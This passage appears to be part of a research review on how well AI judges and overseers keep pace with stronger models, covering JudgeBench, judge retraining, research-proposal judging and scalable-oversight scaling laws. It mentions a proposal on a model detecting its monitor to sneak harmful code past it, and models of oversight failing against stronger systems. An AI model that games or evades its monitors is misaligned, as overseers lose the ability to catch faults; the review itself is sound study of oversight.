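The same pairs should be much easier for judges of 2026. The largest group, 154 pairs, comes from MMLU-Pro, and Choi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 answers 87% of its questions correctly. Since judges grade far more accurately on questions they can solve, JudgeBench scores should rise with each generation. Some of the rise may also come from judges having trained on the pairs, which are public. A high score in 2026 shows that a judge can catch mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024, but it is weak evidence that the judge can catch the mistakes of GPT-6.2 Astra.

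Tan and colleagues point out that the procedure for building the pairs works on any dataset with an answer key and a way to check answers. Unlike the fixed test, it could therefore be repeated every year, using a current model's answers to harder questions. If each year's judges scored about the same on the new pairs, that would be direct evidence that judges keep pace.

### What has made newer judges better

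Much of the improvement in judging correctness appears to come from reasoning before the verdict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares four ordinary language-model judges with 14 "System-1 decision models", which return a verdict quickly without reasoning first. The best of the fast models matched GPT-5.6 on pairwise comparisons when GPT-5.6 did not reason either. In an earlier test, one of the fast models, Jev, was competitive on ordinary preferences but scored 9 to 20 points below the leading judges when it had to verify correctness. To test whether size explained the gap, the researchers compared a fast model of 4 billion parameters with ordinary models of the same size, and they attribute its remaining deficit to the lack of reasoning.

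When given a reference answer, the fast judges matched the reasoning judges on correctness at a small fraction of the cost. So a judge that looks a generation behind may catch up when it is given the answer. This doesn't help with questions at the limit of what models can do, because few of them have reference answers.

The largest comparison of judges gives less reason to think newer judges have solved the old problems. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, another set of answer pairs. They collected about 541,000 verdicts in 118 runs. On MT-Bench, correcting for chance lowered every judge's agreement rate by 33 to 41 percentage points, even for the leading models of April 2026.

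The size of that fall depends on how often the judge disagrees with the labels. From the formula for kappa,

agreement rate − kappa = chance agreement × (1 − agreement rate) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a judge would agree with the labels half the time by chance, the drop from its raw agreement rate to its kappa equals its disagreement rate. For example, a judge that agrees with the labels 65% of the time has a kappa of 0.30, a drop of 35 points. Under the same assumption, even the newest judges disagreed with the MT-Bench labels on at least a third of cases.

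But judges may still have improved. MT-Bench's labels record people's preferences, and people often disagree about the same answers. However good a judge becomes, it cannot agree with these labels much more often than people agree with each other. GPT-4 had already reached about that level in 2023, so the benchmark has little room to show later progress.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank among the 21 could shift by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another. A developer who picks a new judge by its score on a single old benchmark may therefore not get one that is better at the task they need it for.

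Repeating the test with the same judge would not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time. Two judges that companies already use in their products gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time on a repeat, yet were severely biased towards answers in a certain position. But the preference for long answers, a well-known fault of early judges, was very small in all 21 judges under the one set of instructions that Norman and colleagues used.

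### An old judge on new answers

Singh and colleagues tested what happens when the judge stays the same and the evaluated models improve. They trained judges on maths answers from older, weaker models, then had them grade answers from newer, stronger ones. They trained three models with three methods each, which gave nine judges. One method taught the judge to imitate good evaluations written by a teacher model, another taught it to prefer the teacher's good evaluations to the teacher's bad ones, and the third combined the two. As in JudgeBench, each pair held a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one whichever answer came first.

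Some of these judges were clearly weaker than the models they graded. Before they were trained as judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B solved 23% and 26% of the problems in a single attempt, roughly half as many as the stronger group.

All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues trained the same three models on the stronger group's answers instead, which raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table shows the average over the nine combinations, in percentage points relative to an old judge grading old answers.

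| | Weaker models' answers | Stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weaker models' answers | 0 | −3.6 |
| Judge trained on stronger models' answers | −1.1 | +0.5 |

Retrained judges kept pace on average, grading the new answers about as accurately as their predecessors had graded the old ones (lower right cell). The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 4.1, with gains in six of the nine combinations and losses in three. The underlying models were the same throughout, so the recovery came entirely from newer training material. A developer who also switched to a better underlying model might do even better.

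The recovery depended on an answer key, because Singh and colleagues had to know which of the new answers were right to retrain the judge. A developer who wants to grade work that nobody can check has no answer key.

The losses from not retraining are also much smaller than the steep fall in true negative rates that Zhou and colleagues found. The format probably explains part of the difference. A lenient judge that would accept both answers in a pair can still choose the right one, but when it grades answers one at a time, it accepts the wrong ones too. Singh and colleagues' judges had also been trained specifically to compare pairs of answers.

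Some of the loss in accuracy may come from harder questions. A question can supply a pair only if the model sometimes gets it wrong, and strong models rarely get easy questions wrong. So the stronger group's pairs probably tend to come from harder questions, which would lower a judge's accuracy even if the answers were no more convincing.

Judges retrained on new answers lost only a little accuracy on old ones, which matters to a developer who wants to keep comparing new models with old. Training a judge on the older answers and then on the newer ones gave more even results across the two groups than training on either alone. The judges also lost accuracy on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models. New benchmarks usually include both new questions and new models, so a judge may lose accuracy for both reasons.

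### Research proposals

Judging is hardest when the work has no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. If models could do this reliably, they could provide some of the feedback that researchers now give one another, and researchers would waste less time and money on bad ideas.

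Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. One proposal was to study whether a model that can observe the system monitoring it, for example by noticing delays, becomes better at getting harmful code past the monitor.

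At first the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Transcripts of their discussions show some of the reasons. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 23% the two expected different results, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time.

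The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of pairs. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none was clearly different from guessing. Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both near the top of general benchmarks at the time, scored close to chance.

The judges did poorly on a test that should have favoured them, since most were newer than Opus 4.6, the model whose work they were grading. On this task, large gains in general capability have not visibly improved judging.

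The models sometimes seemed to choose proposals for how well they answered the question that had prompted them, despite seeing the researchers' instructions not to dwell on this. When both proposals in a pair were written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

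Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same conditions, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is far worse than guessing. It seems to have judged those pairs by a criterion the researchers did not share. Better instructions or training might correct this, so it is a more hopeful result than a complete lack of judgment.

The comparison may also underrate both the researchers and Fable 5. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little before choosing and could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

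### How much 92 pairs can show

With 92 independent pairs, Fable 5's score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. The 95% interval is 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may be no better than chance, or it may be nearly as good as the researchers. The researchers' score has a similar standard error. The 17-point difference between the two scores is about 2.5 times its own standard error, so the researchers are probably better.

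Comparisons among the models are much less certain. If 19 models all guessed, the best would score about 60% on average by luck. Baig and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and under two prompts and averaged the results, which somewhat reduces the effect of luck. Fable 5's improvement with effort also suggests that its lead is real. Luck can also explain a score a little below 50% on this benchmark, but a guesser would score below 40% only about one time in forty, so a score that low would be a sign of a systematic fault.

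The pairs are also not independent, because they draw on only 50 proposals and one proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs. A judge that misjudged such a proposal could lose up to 11 points for a single mistake. The true margins of error are therefore wider than calculated.

Imperfect labels also limit how high a judge can score. Suppose each researcher has an independent probability q of reporting the preference that most experts would hold. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A judge that always knew what most experts would prefer would score about 87%, so part of the gap between a judge's score and 100% comes from the labels. Baig and colleagues' other estimate of human agreement is 83%, based on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Using that estimate would raise the limit to about 91%.

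Testers need many more pairs to track progress between generations. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% at two standard errors would take about 750 independent pairs per generation if each judged a fresh set, or fewer if both judged the same pairs. A benchmark of that size is possible where labels already exist. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. It uses the reviewers' soundness scores as labels, though soundness is only part of what makes a proposal worth pursuing.

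Other tests of research judgment show the same pattern as TASTE, though less starkly. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 came closest of the AI judges to a human panel's ranking of scientific proposals, with a Kendall correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.57 for individual human reviewers. Ignoring ties, GPT-4.1 put about 71% of pairs in the panel's order and the reviewers put about 79%. Some AI judges gave scores close to the panel's average but ranked the proposals differently, so a judge can look well calibrated and still choose the wrong proposal.

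*rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing new judges on new work. Each model read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted their results and chose among them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. The models were worse at judging their own proposals than at writing them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if checking were easier than doing, although writing a good proposal and picking the best of five are hard to compare. Three language models audited the results, so the finding depends partly on AI judges.

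### If the gap stays the same

None of these experiments covers more than a few generations. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a mathematical model of what might happen over a longer run. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and gives each a rating for that game on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

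1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 400 points below the opponent is expected to win about 9% of the time. Each side's rating in the oversight game depends on its general ability. The rating stays flat while a system is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as its ability increases, and levels off once the system has mastered the game.

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games. They then estimated how often "nested" oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimates are:

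| Game | Chance that nested oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fall further for stronger systems. Debate, the game most like judging, has by far the highest success rate, but even there oversight would fail almost half the time.

An overseer can fall behind the system it judges even if the gap in general ability between them stays constant. Its chance of success stays the same if a point of general ability adds as much to its rating as to the other system's, and falls if it adds less. Suppose the overseer starts with a lead of 200 points in the game, which gives it a 76% chance of winning. Each generation, general ability rises by 100 points, which adds 80 points to the overseer's rating and 100 to the other system's. The lead shrinks by 20 points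 each time, so after ten generations the overseer's chance is down to 50%. The overseer can also fall behind because it masters the game first and stops improving while the stronger system continues to gain.

Smaller steps make each check easier, but more checks have to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, perhaps because hiding a fault is harder than finding one. Crossing a 400-point gap in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues work out the best number of steps for different cases.

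If a developer relies on each judge to check the next, the risk of a failed check accumulates across generations. If each check has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60%, even if the capability gap between each judge and the next never widens. A 90% chance over ten generations would require each check to succeed about 99% of the time.

The four games are only loosely similar to grading, because an overseer in a game faces an opponent that is trying to win, while most evaluated AIs are not trying to fool anyone, at least until training rewards them for it. The model also assumes that the gap in ability is the main cause of failure, which is disputed even for training. And a judge does not have to depend on the judges before it. If testers label a fresh sample of answers in every generation, as Singh and colleagues could with their answer key, they can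 find a bad judge and replace it before it is used to validate another.
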